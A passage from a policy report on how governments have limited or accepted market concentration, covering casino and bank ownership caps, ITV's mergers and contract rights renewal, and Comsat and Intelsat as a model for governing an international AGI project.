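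A government can also tie a discount to what the winner will do, which is harder to fake through an affiliate than company size. Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025), using data from Canada's 2023 auction of 3,800 MHz licences. They used five major carriers' bids in each round to estimate what the carriers were willing to pay, then simulated an auction in which carriers could choose lower prices in return for stronger commitments to build networks. In the simulation, the number of licences with the strongest commitments rose by about 20 per cent, which would bring coverage to another 3.3 million people. Revenue fell, but by less than the estimated cost of the extra construction. The researchers assumed that carriers respond only to current prices and their own use of a licence, so they could not test whether such a discount would stop an incumbent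 from buying spectrum to exclude a rival.

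## Casinos and banks: limits on what one licence holder may accumulate

The broadcast and spectrum rules capped a quantity, such as households or megahertz. New Jersey also began with a fixed limit for its casinos, but since 1995 its regulators have instead had to judge whether a licence would give one holder too much of the market. American banking law still uses fixed percentages, but they restrict only purchases of other institutions, and regulators can waive them when the institution being bought is failing.

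### New Jersey's three-licence limit and what replaced it

New Jersey allows casinos only in Atlantic City. The Casino Control Act originally limited each person to three casino licences. By 1990 Donald Trump had reached the limit with Trump Plaza, Trump's Castle and the Taj Mahal. The limit was easy to apply, but it counted the city's smallest casino the same as its largest. It also did not depend on the number of casinos in the market, although three licences would be most of a market with five casinos and only a modest part of one with twenty.

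In 1995 the New Jersey legislature replaced its numerical limit on casino licences with a test of economic concentration. Under the State of New Jersey's *Article 6. Licensing*, nobody may receive or hold a casino licence if this would result in "undue economic concentration" in Atlantic City, meaning a degree of "actual or potential domination" that would substantially impede competition among casinos or harm the industry's economic stability. Elsewhere in the act, the state explains that it wants competition so that visitors find varied attractions and exceptional facilities, and that stable casinos are also in the public interest. These aims can conflict, because a large owner may be able to keep a struggling casino open when a small owner could not.

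The Casino Control Commission, which grants the licences, must consider eleven criteria. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | What the commission considers |
|---|---|
| Size | The holder's present market shares, the expected increase, and the shares of the other holders |
| Condition of the industry | Present and projected finances, demand, competition and any trend towards consolidation |
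| Independence | Whether the holder's casinos have separate organisations or obligations |
| Growth | The effect on the future development of the industry and the city |
| Entry | The barriers that new companies face, and whether this licence would add to them |
| Customers | Whether they would suffer, or get better services |
| Necessity | Whether a restriction is necessary to preserve competition |
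| Anything else | Any other evidence the commission thinks relevant |

The commission measures size in eleven ways: the holder's share of casinos, floor space, hotel rooms, slot machines, gaming tables, net revenue and employees, and four measures of the money players stake and lose. It therefore avoids having to choose a single measure, which a regulator calculating an HHI for frontier AI would have to do. But the act doesn't weight the measures or specify what share is too large, so an applicant has about as little certainty as a broadcaster had under the 1965 Policy Statement.

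The attribution rule covers licences held by parent companies and subsidiaries, and by anyone the state has to vet in connection with a licence. A company that manages a casino for its owner generally needs a casino licence too, which makes it hard to avoid the test by running casinos under contract.

The test applies to holding a licence as well as receiving one. If three rivals closed and left one company with most of the city's gambling, the commission could act against that company even though it had bought nothing. The FCC's mobile spectrum screen, by contrast, applies when a carrier acquires more spectrum.

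New Jersey has also tried to make entry cheaper. A standard casino hotel must have at least 500 rooms, which keeps out companies without much capital. Since 2011 a pilot programme has offered up to two licences for hotels that open with 200. At least one of the two must be a "staged" licence, whose holder must start expanding within two years and reach 500 rooms within five. If more than two companies apply, the commission ranks them on criteria that include jobs, speed of development and benefits to the neighbourhood, with a preference for staged projects. The programme gives newcomers no advantage over incumbents. The act does not list an applicant's other casinos among the criteria, and it lets an existing casino company operate a small casino on behalf of the licence holder.

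### The Caesars merger of 2020

In 2019 Eldorado Resorts, which owned the Tropicana in Atlantic City, agreed to buy Caesars Entertainment, which owned Caesars, Harrah's and Bally's. The combined company would have four of the city's nine casinos and, according to GGB News' *NJ Regulators Face Backlash Over AC Deed Restrictions*, about 42 per cent of the market. The commission could reject the deal, but Dan Heneghan, its former spokesman, told Reorg (2019) that it was more likely to impose restrictions or require a sale.

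The companies acted before the commission did, agreeing in April 2020 to sell Bally's to Twin River, a Rhode Island company, for $25 million. According to WHYY's *New Jersey regulators mulling Eldorado buyout of Caesars*, two antitrust analysts told the commission that this reduced the concern about concentration. After the sale, the new company would own three of the city's nine casinos, as Caesars had before the merger, and the city would still have seven separate casino owners. But the new company's share of revenue would still rise, because it would have the Tropicana in place of Bally's, which was a much weaker business. The deal would have passed the old three-licence limit once the sale was complete, but the newer test let the commission look beyond the number of licences.

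The state's Division of Gaming Enforcement, which investigates applicants, hired the consultancy Bates White to study the merger. Bates White found that divestitures, investment and the removal of restrictions on the use of former casino sites would reduce the harm to competition. The division also worried about the scale of the merger and the unknown effects of the coronavirus pandemic. On its advice, the commission approved the deal in July 2020 with 39 conditions (Atlantic County Economic Alliance, 2021). The merged company had to make large investments in its Atlantic City casinos within three years and keep them all open for at least five.

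A ban on closing casinos may protect jobs, but it also deals with a problem of concentration. Suppose a casino takes in $100 million a year and makes a profit of $10 million. If its owner has no other casino, there is no reason to close it. But suppose the owner also has three of the city's eight other casinos, and the gamblers would spread evenly across those eight if this one closed. Three eighths of the revenue ($37.5 million) would then move to the owner's other casinos. If they keep 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, the owner gains $15 million there and gives up only the $10 million from the closed casino.

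An owner who closes a casino for this reason also has to stop anyone from reopening it. Deed restrictions can do this. Those on the Claridge, the Atlantic Club and the Showboat, all former Caesars properties, were intended to keep the new owners from competing with Caesars' casinos. The division recommended that the commission lift the restrictions, but the commission declined. GGB News reported that the owners of two of the buildings appealed.

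This is the weakest part of the decision, because the act names barriers to entry as a criterion and the state's own expert had recommended lifting the restrictions. Lifting them could have helped new competitors indefinitely, whereas the minimum ban on closures expired in 2025.

Other authorities reached different results on the same merger. The FTC (2020) required Eldorado to sell its only casino in South Lake Tahoe and its only one in the Bossier City-Shreveport area, and arranged to enforce the sale of another in Kansas City if Eldorado failed to complete it. In Indiana, where regulators also objected to "undue economic concentration", the company had to sell three of its five casinos, according to GGB News' *Eldorado Resorts Gets Final OK for Caesars Deal*. The local markets differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that New Jersey was too lenient. But an applicant could not have predicted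 either state's remedy from the phrase "undue economic concentration" alone.

In May 2026 Caesars agreed to a $17.6 billion takeover by Fertitta Entertainment (Fazelpoor, 2026, *Caesars agrees to $17.6B Fertitta acquisition deal*). Fertitta owns the Golden Nugget in Atlantic City, so one owner would again have four of the nine casinos, according to 6abc's *$17.6 billion deal*. If each casino had an equal share of revenue and the other five had separate owners, the merger would raise the HHI from 1,852 to 2,593. That is far above the threshold at which the federal agencies presume against a merger, although actual revenue shares would give a different figure.

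Tyrrell (2026), in *Comments on the Potential Merger of Fertitta Entertainment and Caesars Entertainment*, expects debate over the concentration clause and thinks approval will depend on what Fertitta promises to do. The FTC asked the companies for more information around mid-September 2026, according to the deal-tracking site Acquiry, and they still needed New Jersey's approval.

### A ceiling on buying deposits

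Before 1994, American states could largely keep out banks from other states. The Riegle-Neal Act opened the country to interstate banking that year, and Congress added ceilings so that a few banks could not buy up the rest. Under Justia's *1994 US Code*, regulators may not approve an interstate merger if the resulting bank would control more than 10 per cent of all deposits in insured American institutions. The calculation includes the bank's affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the ceiling by dividing its deposits among subsidiaries. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 103-328* (1994) also put a nationwide limit on acquisitions by bank holding companies.

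The ceiling applies only to mergers and acquisitions. New Rules Project's *Market Share Caps* explains that a bank may still pass 10 per cent by attracting new customers. The table shows the effect on a bank that begins with 9 per cent, or $900 billion of an assumed national total of $10 trillion.

| What the bank does | Share afterwards | Can regulators approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wins $300 billion of deposits from rivals through better rates and service | 12% | It needs no approval under the ceiling |
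| Buys an out-of-state bank with $100 billion | 10% | Yes |
| Buys an out-of-state bank with $150 billion | 10.5% | No |
| Grows to 12% by itself, then buys an out-of-state bank with $10 billion | 12.1% | No |
| Grows to 12% by itself, then buys a failing bank with $50 billion | 12.5% | Yes, under an exception |

The regulator looks at the total after the purchase, so a bank that has grown past the ceiling can't buy even a very small healthy bank in another state.

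If the aim is competition, there are good reasons to treat growth and acquisitions differently. Buying a bank with $300 billion of deposits removes a competitor, whereas winning those deposits by offering something customers prefer leaves rivals in business and able to win them back. A ceiling on growth would also be awkward to enforce, since the bank would have to turn depositors away or pay them less until some left.

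The distinction between growth by acquisition and other growth makes less sense if the aim is to avoid dependence on a few institutions. The failure of a bank with 12 per cent of the country's deposits would do much the same damage however the bank reached that size. A limit on acquisitions slows the growth of such banks but can't rule them out. New Jersey's test could in principle reach a casino company that grew too large without acquisitions, though the commission would then have to take a licence from a successful business or make it sell a casino.

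### The 2010 limit on liabilities

Besides taking deposits, a large financial company can fund itself by issuing bonds or borrowing overnight from other firms, and the financial crisis of 2008 showed how quickly that kind of lending can stop. Congress therefore added a second ceiling in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A financial company may not take over another company if its liabilities afterwards would exceed 10 per cent of the combined liabilities of all American financial companies.

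Suppose those combined liabilities are $20 trillion and a bank has $1.9 trillion of them, or 9.5 per cent. The deposit ceiling would not stop it from buying a securities firm with $200 billion in liabilities and no deposits, but the 2010 limit would, because the bank's share of liabilities would rise to 10.5 per cent. For most American banking groups, regulators calculate liabilities as risk-weighted assets minus regulatory capital. A group can therefore make room for a purchase by raising money from shareholders or moving into safer assets, which also make it less likely to fail.

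Like the deposit ceiling, the 2010 limit does not restrict internal growth. It also exempts purchases of failing banks and very small purchases, if the Federal Reserve consents. The same act extended the deposit ceiling, which had covered only deals involving banks, to deals involving savings institutions.

### First Republic and the exception for failing banks

The 1994 law let regulators waive some of its rules when a merger involves a failing bank or one that receives federal help, according to the statute-summary site PolicyRisk. Congress allowed this because a bank can run out of money within days when depositors lose confidence, and a regulator may have one weekend to find a buyer. The banks with enough money and staff to take over a large failed bank that quickly are often the ones closest to the ceiling.

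JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, was already above the deposit ceiling in 2023. That spring, First Republic, a San Francisco bank with about $229 billion in assets, lost more than $100 billion in deposits in a few weeks. California's banking regulator closed it on 1 May. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, sold it to JPMorgan the same day.

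JPMorgan took over about $92 billion of First Republic's deposits and nearly all its assets, and paid the FDIC $10.6 billion. The FDIC agreed to share losses on many of the loans and provided $50 billion in financing. It estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $13 billion. If First Republic had been healthy, the ceiling would have prevented JPMorgan from buying it.

Smaller banks, reportedly including PNC and Citizens, had also bid. But the law generally requires the FDIC to choose the option least costly to its fund, so it could not simply prefer a smaller buyer at a higher cost. A diversification preference would have required it to give some weight to the bidder's size. The law instead removed the ceiling and left the FDIC to compare bids by cost. The largest bank may have an advantage in that comparison because it can spread costs over more customers and borrow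 more cheaply.

First Republic held only about half a per cent of national deposits, so this sale did not change the structure of American banking, but a series of such sales could. If the ceiling stops the largest banks from buying healthy rivals but lets them take over failed ones, they grow by acquisition only in crises, when people are most worried about depending on them. Neither ceiling makes them shrink afterwards. An exception that permanently enlarges the buyer therefore weakens a limit meant to prevent dependence, even if each use of the exception is justified.

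Refusing every such purchase would also be unwise, because a failing bank usually can't wait for another buyer without losing its depositors. When Canada blocked the sale of Mobilicity to Telus, by contrast, the mobile network could keep working until another buyer came forward.

A legislature could make the exception temporary by letting the largest bank buy the failed one over the weekend, on condition that it sold an equal amount of deposits to smaller banks within, say, five years. The bank would bid less on those terms, and the difference would be the cost of maintaining the limit. The legislature could also let a smaller bidder win if its offer is within a stated margin of the best one. If the largest bank's offer would cost the fund $13 billion and a smaller bank's $13.5 billion, a 5 per cent margin would let the smaller bank win at an extra cost of $500 million.

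### Economies of scale and weak firms

Critics often object that these ceilings stop banks from reaching an efficient size. A large bank can spread the cost of software, security and legal compliance over more customers, and may become safer by lending in more regions. The economists Joseph Hughes and Loretta Mester found in 2013 that economies of scale continued even among the largest American banks. If they are right, a ceiling on purchases makes banking more expensive than necessary.

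Richard Davies and Belinda Tracey questioned this evidence in 2014. Lenders may charge the largest banks less interest because they expect a government rescue, which makes those banks look more efficient than they are. When Davies and Tracey adjusted for this advantage, the economies of scale largely disappeared. Hughes and Mester had tested for such an advantage and did not think it explained their results, so the question remains open. Even if the economies are real, a bank can still grow large enough under the ceilings to get them, but it must do so by winning customers, which takes longer.

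Another objection is that ceilings protect badly run firms by excluding the strongest potential buyers. An inefficient bank's managers have less to fear from a takeover if the largest banks can't make an offer, and its shareholders may get a lower price. This is a weak objection to a 10 per cent ceiling, because only a few banks are near it and the others may still bid. It would matter more in an industry with six firms, where a similar rule might exclude every buyer able to run the business.

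The conditions in Atlantic City could themselves protect a weak casino. A ban on closures makes the owner keep it open even if it loses money because it is a poor business, which may leave less money for the owner's better properties. The commission limited this cost by applying the ban for only a set number of years. The ban may still have been worth its cost in 2020, when nobody could tell failing casinos from those that were empty because of the pandemic.

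### How long the limits have lasted

New Jersey's three-licence limit lasted about 18 years. The test that replaced it has lasted 31 and will now apply to a second Caesars merger. It has probably lasted longer partly because it is vague. A company that wants to exceed a fixed limit has to get the law changed, but under a flexible test it can offer to sell a casino or invest in the ones it keeps. Such a test may stay in force for decades without preventing much concentration.

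The national deposit ceiling for banks has been 10 per cent since 1994, and both it and the liabilities limit were still in force in 2026. The act also capped a bank's share of deposits in any one state at 30 per cent, but let each state raise, lower or abolish that cap. According to ILSR, a group that campaigns for local ownership, only Michigan and Utah abolished theirs in the first few years. Over a later ten-year period more than 15 states did, often at the request of bank lobbyists and in many cases without local press coverage.

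The state and national ceilings came from the same act and applied to the same industry, so the comparison is unusually close. The main difference is that banks could lobby one state legislature at a time to remove the state ceilings, while removing the national ceiling takes an act of Congress. The national ceiling also has no periodic review like the one that gave broadcasters regular chances to challenge the television cap. Because it is a percentage, Congress has not had to raise it as the economy grew.

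The exception for failing banks may have helped the national ceiling to last. It allowed JPMorgan to buy First Republic in 2023 under existing law, while the ceiling still prevents JPMorgan from buying a healthy bank in another state. Without the exception, regulators would have had to reject the bid that the FDIC judged least costly to its insurance fund, and Congress might have come under pressure to raise the ceiling for everyone.

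## ITV, Comsat and Intelsat: regulators that accepted concentration

New Jersey and Congress wrote their casino and banking rules to stop any one company from accumulating too much of an industry. Other governments have expected one or a few organisations to control an industry whatever the rules. Such a government can delay concentration, allow it subject to conduct conditions (rules on how the resulting company behaves, not what it owns), or create a single body and divide its shares or votes among many parties. Britain delayed the consolidation of ITV, its main commercial television network, and later relied on conduct conditions. The United States divided the shares and board seats of its satellite company, Comsat, and agreed with its allies to share votes in an international organisation, Intelsat.

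### ITV's regional licences and the bar on takeovers

ITV began in 1955 as a network of separate companies, each licensed to broadcast in its own region. The Broadcasting Act 1990 required a new regulator, the Independent Television Commission, to award the next licences by sealed bid. An applicant's programme plans had to meet a quality threshold, and the highest bidder among those that passed would normally win. The commission announced the winners of 15 regional licences in October 1991. Carlton won the London weekday licence from Thames with a bid of about £43 million a year. Central kept its Midlands licence for £2,000 a year because nobody bid against it.

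Ownership rules were separate from the auction. A company could hold at most two regional licences, and only if one covered a small region. The commission could also revoke a licence if its holder changed hands without approval before January 1994, a year after the new licences took effect. Without this power, a company that had failed the quality test could have bought the winner soon after the auction.

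The table shows how ministers and Parliament relaxed the limits, and which takeovers followed.

| From | Limit on regional licences | Takeovers that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Two, only one of them large; no change of control without approval until 1994 | Yorkshire bought Tyne Tees, with approval |
| 1994 | Any two, except both London licences | Carlton bought Central; Granada bought London Weekend; Meridian's owner bought Anglia |
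| 1996 | Any number up to 15 per cent of the national television audience, except both London licences | Carlton bought Westcountry; Granada bought Yorkshire and Tyne Tees; Meridian's owner bought HTV |
| 2003 | None, subject to merger law | Carlton and Granada merged |

The bar on takeovers achieved its limited aim of making the winners launch the services they had promised. It had little lasting effect on the number of owners, because ministers loosened the limit on holdings just as the bar expired. The larger ITV companies had argued that the old limit left them exposed to buyers from continental Europe, who held no British licences and so could bid freely. Three large takeovers followed within months of the change. By 2002 Carlton and Granada held all 11 licences for England and Wales between them.

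### The 2003 merger

Carlton and Granada announced their merger on 16 October 2002, and the government referred it to the Competition Commission the following March, according to the Office of Fair Trading's *Proposed agreed merger of Carlton Communications Plc and Granada Plc* (2003). The two companies mostly broadcast to different regions, but both sold airtime to national advertisers. The Media Leader, a trade publication, reported at the time that together they controlled 52 per cent of television advertising.

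The commission saw no serious threat to competition for ITV licences. It did find harm in advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of its report. Other channels were not close enough substitutes for ITV, because only ITV could regularly attract very large evening audiences. An advertiser launching a new car could buy time on ten small channels and still not reach as many people at once.

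One remedy would have made the companies sell both of their sales departments, so that two independent firms competed to sell airtime for an ITV with a single owner. Marketing Week's *Ad industry slams ITV merger ruling* (2003) reported that the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, which represents advertising agencies, lobbied hard for this. The companies replied that it would defeat the purpose of the merger. Four of the commission's five members preferred a conduct condition called contract rights renewal (CRR). The fifth, Sarah Brown, thought that only the sale of both departments would work, according to The Media Leader. The Independent reported that the Office of Fair Trading also questioned whether CRR was "capable of effective implementation and monitoring".

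Patricia Hewitt, the trade secretary, followed the majority and accepted the companies' undertakings in November 2003. These undertakings included separate protections for the owners of the other regional licences, according to the UK government's *Notice of decision to release certain undertakings*. The merged company, ITV plc, bought the Channel Islands licence in 2011 and the Northern Irish one in 2016. It now holds 13 of the 15 regional licences, and the Scottish company STV holds the other two.

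### How contract rights renewal worked

An advertiser usually promised an ITV company a share of its television budget in return for a discount from the average price of airtime. Advertisers feared that the merged company would demand a larger share for the same discount, and CRR dealt with this demand. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which now enforces the undertakings, describes the system in its *Final decision on changes proposed by ITV to the sale of advertising* (2022).

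Each advertiser, or the agency that bought airtime for it, could renew its 2003 contract without committing more of its budget to ITV's main channel, ITV1, or accepting a smaller discount. If the advertiser or agency wanted a different contract, ITV had to offer fair and reasonable terms, and CRR then protected the new contract in the same way. An independent adjudicator settled disputes. Further rules covered new advertisers, advertisers that changed agencies, and agencies that merged.

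The undertakings also tied each commitment to ITV1's audience. Suppose an advertiser has promised ITV1 half of its annual television budget. If ITV1's share of viewing falls by a tenth, the advertiser may cut its promise to 45 per cent and keep its full discount. If every advertiser does the same, ITV1's revenue falls in proportion to its audience, and the price of reaching each viewer stays the same. If they all keep spending the original amount, that price rises by 11 per cent.

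CRR therefore gave advertisers a way to resist a price rise, but it did not fix the price. A conduct condition of this kind works only if customers are willing to use it.

### What later reviews found

The undertakings were to last at least three years. In 2009 the Office of Fair Trading asked the Competition Commission to review them. ITV wanted CRR abolished, and in January 2010 called it a "disproportionate remedy" that changes in the advertising market had overtaken (ITV, 2010). The commission kept it, reasoning that no other channel could deliver audiences as large and that ITV could therefore still exploit its position (Competition Commission, *CC publishes final decision on CRR*).

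The commission did make one concession, which was to let ITV include two newer channels in the calculation. One repeated ITV1's programmes an hour later and the other showed them in high definition. Anyone who switched to these had counted as a lost ITV1 viewer, so advertisers could cut their commitments even though ITV still had the audience. This problem would have been hard to foresee when the undertakings were written in 2003, and a conduct condition that lasts long enough will usually need changes like this.

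The strongest evidence against CRR comes from *The ITV merger ten years on* (2013), by the media research firm Enders Analysis. Advertisers pay more to reach a viewer on ITV1 than on other channels, and this premium rose almost continuously after 2003, even though CRR gave them the means to stop it. Enders attributed the increase to the channel's lasting appeal and found little sign that ITV's salespeople had bargained harder. Advertisers kept paying because they wanted large audiences. Enders concluded that CRR had become "increasingly irrelevant".

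That does not quite show that CRR failed. The premium might have risen faster without it, and the protection against larger commitments would have had some value even to advertisers who never needed to invoke it. But nobody can observe what ITV would have charged without CRR. The effect of selling the two sales departments would have been easier to judge, because observers could have checked whether the two sellers competed for contracts.

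Supervision also continued long after the merger. In 2022 ITV asked the CMA to let it simplify the scale by which it priced advertisements by length. Carlton and Granada had used different scales, so ITV still could not sell one national slot as a single purchase. The proposed change raised the price of a 20-second slot from 80 or 83 per cent of the 30-second price, depending on the region, to 85 per cent. The CMA held two consultations, received one response in total, and consented in October, more than three months after the first consultation opened.

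CRR was still in force then, almost 19 years after the merger, and had outlasted every limit on how many ITV licences a company could hold. One likely reason is that it protected a few well-organised customers who noticed any attempt to remove it, whereas no comparable group had defended the ownership limits.

### Sky's offer for ITV

In July 2026 Comcast's pay-television company, Sky, agreed to buy ITV's broadcasting and streaming business for up to £1.6 billion. The licences it would acquire carry public service duties, including national and regional news, until 2034, according to Advanced Television's *Sky acquires ITV M&E business* (2026).

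Estimates of the resulting concentration vary widely. Digiday's *Advertisers look for advantage in Sky’s ITV deal* puts the combined company's share of television advertising at 44 per cent. Sky prefers to compare it with all British advertising, of which it would have 6.5 per cent. Streaming Media's *Comcast Secures Lock on UK Commercial TV* puts its share of the television market at more than 70 per cent. The difference between 44 and 70 may partly depend on whether the estimates include advertising that Sky sells for channels it does not own. Sky will lose some of that business in 2027, when Channel 4 takes over the sale of Channel 5's airtime.

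The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, intervened on 4 November. The CMA's *Sky / ITV merger inquiry* (2026) lists her grounds, which include free expression in the news, a wide enough range of views, and enough people in control of the media that serve each audience. The CMA and Ofcom, the communications regulator, must report by 27 January 2027.

The likely remedies again concern conduct. Enders Analysis' *Sky and ITV broadcast* (2026) notes that Sky has offered commitments on news and public service programmes, and the IPA wants regulators to consider protections for advertisers. Paolo Pescatore, an analyst quoted in Observer's *Sky CEO Dana Strong Faces Scrutiny Over Her £1.6B ITV Advertising Deal* (2026), expects that Sky may have to accept binding safeguards in all three areas, but warns that excessive concessions could remove the reason for the deal. This gives Sky some bargaining power,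 but only over a regulator that wants the merger to happen and is not prepared to refuse it.

### Comsat: one company with divided ownership

In Britain the single company came first and the conditions followed. The United States planned for a single satellite company before it existed.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that AT&T, the telephone company that handled almost all international calls from the United States, told the FCC in 1960 that it planned a global satellite system. Officials expected AT&T to serve mainly the profitable routes to Europe, while the government wanted to reach developing countries before Soviet influence did. The Defense Department preferred private ownership of the system because it expected legislation to take longer, but the Justice Department feared a monopoly and preferred public ownership. The Museum of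 Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation* describes the congressional hearings of 1961 and 1962 as a struggle between public advocates and private businesses.

The compromise was Comsat, a private, for-profit company with a structure set by law. The U.S. *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* divided control among the president, telephone and telegraph carriers such as AT&T, and other investors.

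| | Carriers | Other shareholders | The president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board of 15 | 6 | 6 | 3, with the Senate's consent |
| Share of the company | At most 50 per cent together | The rest, with no holder above 10 per cent | None |
| Further rule | No carrier may vote for more than three directors | First shares to cost no more than $100 each | Terms of three years |

The limit on voting mattered because the Act set no ceiling on what a single carrier could own within the carriers' half. A carrier with 30 per cent of Comsat would have held 60 per cent of the carriers' shares, enough to choose all six of their directors in a simple majority vote. The Act let it vote for only three, a fifth of the board. AT&T was close to this position, having bought about 29 per cent. The FCC could also order one carrier to sell shares to another at a fair price. The attribution rules were strict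 for the time and counted votes and shares held through subsidiaries, affiliates or nominees.

Congress gave several reasons for this structure in the Act's opening declaration. It wanted to work with other countries to establish, as soon as practicable, a global system that would also serve poorer regions. It chose a private corporation to allow the "widest possible participation by private enterprise". These reasons better explain why the company should be private and widely owned than why there should be only one. Congress did not claim in the declaration that a second system would waste money. It allowed for other systems if the national interest required them, and expressly reserved the right to amend or repeal the Act.

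Congress also imposed conduct conditions. It required that all authorised carriers have equal access to the satellites, and it directed the FCC to ensure competition among equipment suppliers and regulate charges.

The carriers owned undersea cables, which competed with satellites for the same calls. A cross-ownership rule would have kept them out of Comsat, but Congress gave them up to half the shares and six directors. This brought in their money and their cooperation, which Comsat needed because it had to sell its capacity through them. The weakness of this structure was that some of Comsat's directors represented companies that might profit if satellites grew slowly.

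In 1969, after several carriers had sold shares, Congress changed how shareholders elected Comsat's board so that the carriers' number of seats would fall with their holdings. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, reproduces the amendment in its collection of space law. The rules on the board and shareholdings lapsed on 17 March 2000, according to the U.S. Code, and the defence company Lockheed Martin completed its purchase of Comsat later that year.

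### Intelsat: votes by usage

Comsat was the American member of Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up in 1964 to own the global satellite system. Members invested money, paid for the capacity they used and shared the returns. Comsat managed the system, and other companies competed for contracts to build it.

Votes in Intelsat depended on each member's expected usage, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. Its share would fall as more countries joined, but never below 50.5 per cent, so no decision could pass without its support.

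The allies' influence came from special majorities. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 per cent, so the United States needed some European support. For some decisions, such as those on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch contract for two months if they all opposed it, but the United States could then proceed with the other three countries. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

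This arrangement divided influence without creating competition. The 1964 agreements did not allow separate regional systems, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade.

The United States had won these terms by promising to renegotiate them, and permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. A country with 55 per cent of the traffic would have lost 15 points of voting power and its majority. By 1979 Comsat had given up managing Intelsat. The agreements also included a procedure for setting up separate systems, which proved at least as important as the new voting rules.

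Domestic satellites began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, and because its rules forbade price discrimination, customers in poor countries paid less too. Forethought says rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat because of this pressure and the end of the Cold War. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

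None of the voting rules survived in the private company, which left only ordinary merger review and licensing to limit Intelsat's acquisitions. A group of investment firms bought Intelsat in 2005, and the next year regulators allowed it to buy PanAmSat, a major competitor that had first broken its monopoly on private international service. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, bought it in 2025 for $3.1 billion.

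### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Forethought thinks Intelsat fits better than the usual models, the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN, because AGI, like satellite communication, would have mainly commercial uses but great strategic importance.

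The proposal borrows three features from Intelsat. Weighted votes with special majorities would leave the United States in control while giving its allies real influence. A small group of founders could agree quickly on temporary terms, as Intelsat's members did within two years of the 1962 Act, and postpone the hardest questions. Other countries could join later with more limited access to the technology.

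Forethought identifies four differences between satellites and AGI, and does not think that any of them defeats the comparison.

The possible benefits of AGI are much larger than those of satellite communications. This could make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth having, but it also makes how the benefits are divided more important. AGI would also have greater military value, so the United States might refuse to share it with more than a few close allies. Governments had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every launch, whereas private companies lead AI development and own nearly all the chips. The United States also needs its allies more than it did in 1964, because it relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them. The allies could therefore demand better terms, which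 might slow the negotiations.

Private ownership seems the most serious of these for a licensing authority. In 1962 Congress could design Comsat before anyone had a commercial satellite network to protect. An AI project would have to buy out, exclude or admit companies that already have models, customers and data centres. If it admitted them, as Congress admitted the carriers to Comsat, it would face the same conflict of interest, because a developer on the board could profit from models that compete with the project's.

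The voting rules might also protect members less than they did in Intelsat. Dissatisfied countries had more bargaining power there because they could eventually launch their own satellites. A later Forethought proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, would give the project a legal or de facto monopoly on AGI, leaving members without a comparable alternative. The same proposal aims to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. But a 40 per cent ceiling on votes is of little use if the country that operates the computers can ignore the result, and Forethought's first paper leaves open how to enforce commitments against a member that has gained a decisive advantage.

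One reader objected on the forum page for *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* that an international project could hardly stop the technology from spreading. Forethought lists this among the questions for future work. Whether one project would be better than several is a separate question from how to govern one, and Forethought does not argue that an international project is desirable. It accepts that centralising AGI might be both undesirable and avoidable.

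### Whether planning for concentration causes it

Critics of all these arrangements can argue that a government that plans for concentration helps produce it. If officials announce that only a few firms will survive, investors will avoid the others, and large firms will buy rivals, expecting approval. The rules may even forbid competition, as Intelsat's did until 1973.

ITV is good evidence for this view. Each relaxation let companies buy rivals that the previous rule had protected, and the larger companies then had more to gain from the next one. The limits remained enforceable, since the regulator only had to count licences and, later, measure audiences. Ministers chose to loosen them because they accepted that British broadcasters needed to be bigger, and consolidation looked inevitable partly because ministers kept permitting it.

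Defenders reply that a limit gives no protection if it can't be enforced. If a government insists on five owners where the market supports one, four may fail or survive in name only, and the fifth will operate without conditions because the law assumes it has competitors. Several of Canada's mobile entrants failed even though the government had reserved licences for them and blocked an early sale. In 1962 the realistic alternative to Comsat was probably an AT&T system, so a ban on concentration would have delayed satellites or left them to AT&T unless another builder was available.

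The reply is persuasive only when the government has tested the claim that its limit cannot work. The companies that would benefit from concentration have an incentive to call it inevitable, and they usually know more about the industry's costs than the regulator does. If an open invitation to rival builders or a set-aside attracts no credible bid, that is better evidence than an incumbent's forecast. Even if the test supports the forecast, it may be true only for a time. Few countries could have built a satellite system in 1964, but several had one 20 years later.

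A government can reduce the risk by accepting concentration in a way it can later reverse. The clause on additional systems in the 1962 Act and the procedure for separate systems in the 1973 agreements both allowed competitors to enter once they could afford to. CRR also allowed this, but it did not restore competition between the two ITV sales departments, which would have been much harder to separate after two decades of joint operation than in 2003.

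## AI chips and data-centre sites: limits in the allocation of compute

Governments have rationed both the advanced chips that companies need to build frontier AI and the sites where those chips run. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, and in January 2025 it published quotas for most of the world. It also planned to lease a few federal sites to competing applicants, and Singapore has twice invited companies to compete for permission to build data centres. Most of these limits concern countries, electricity or security, but they also affect which companies get compute, sometimes in ways their drafters did not mention.

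### The quotas in the Diffusion Rule

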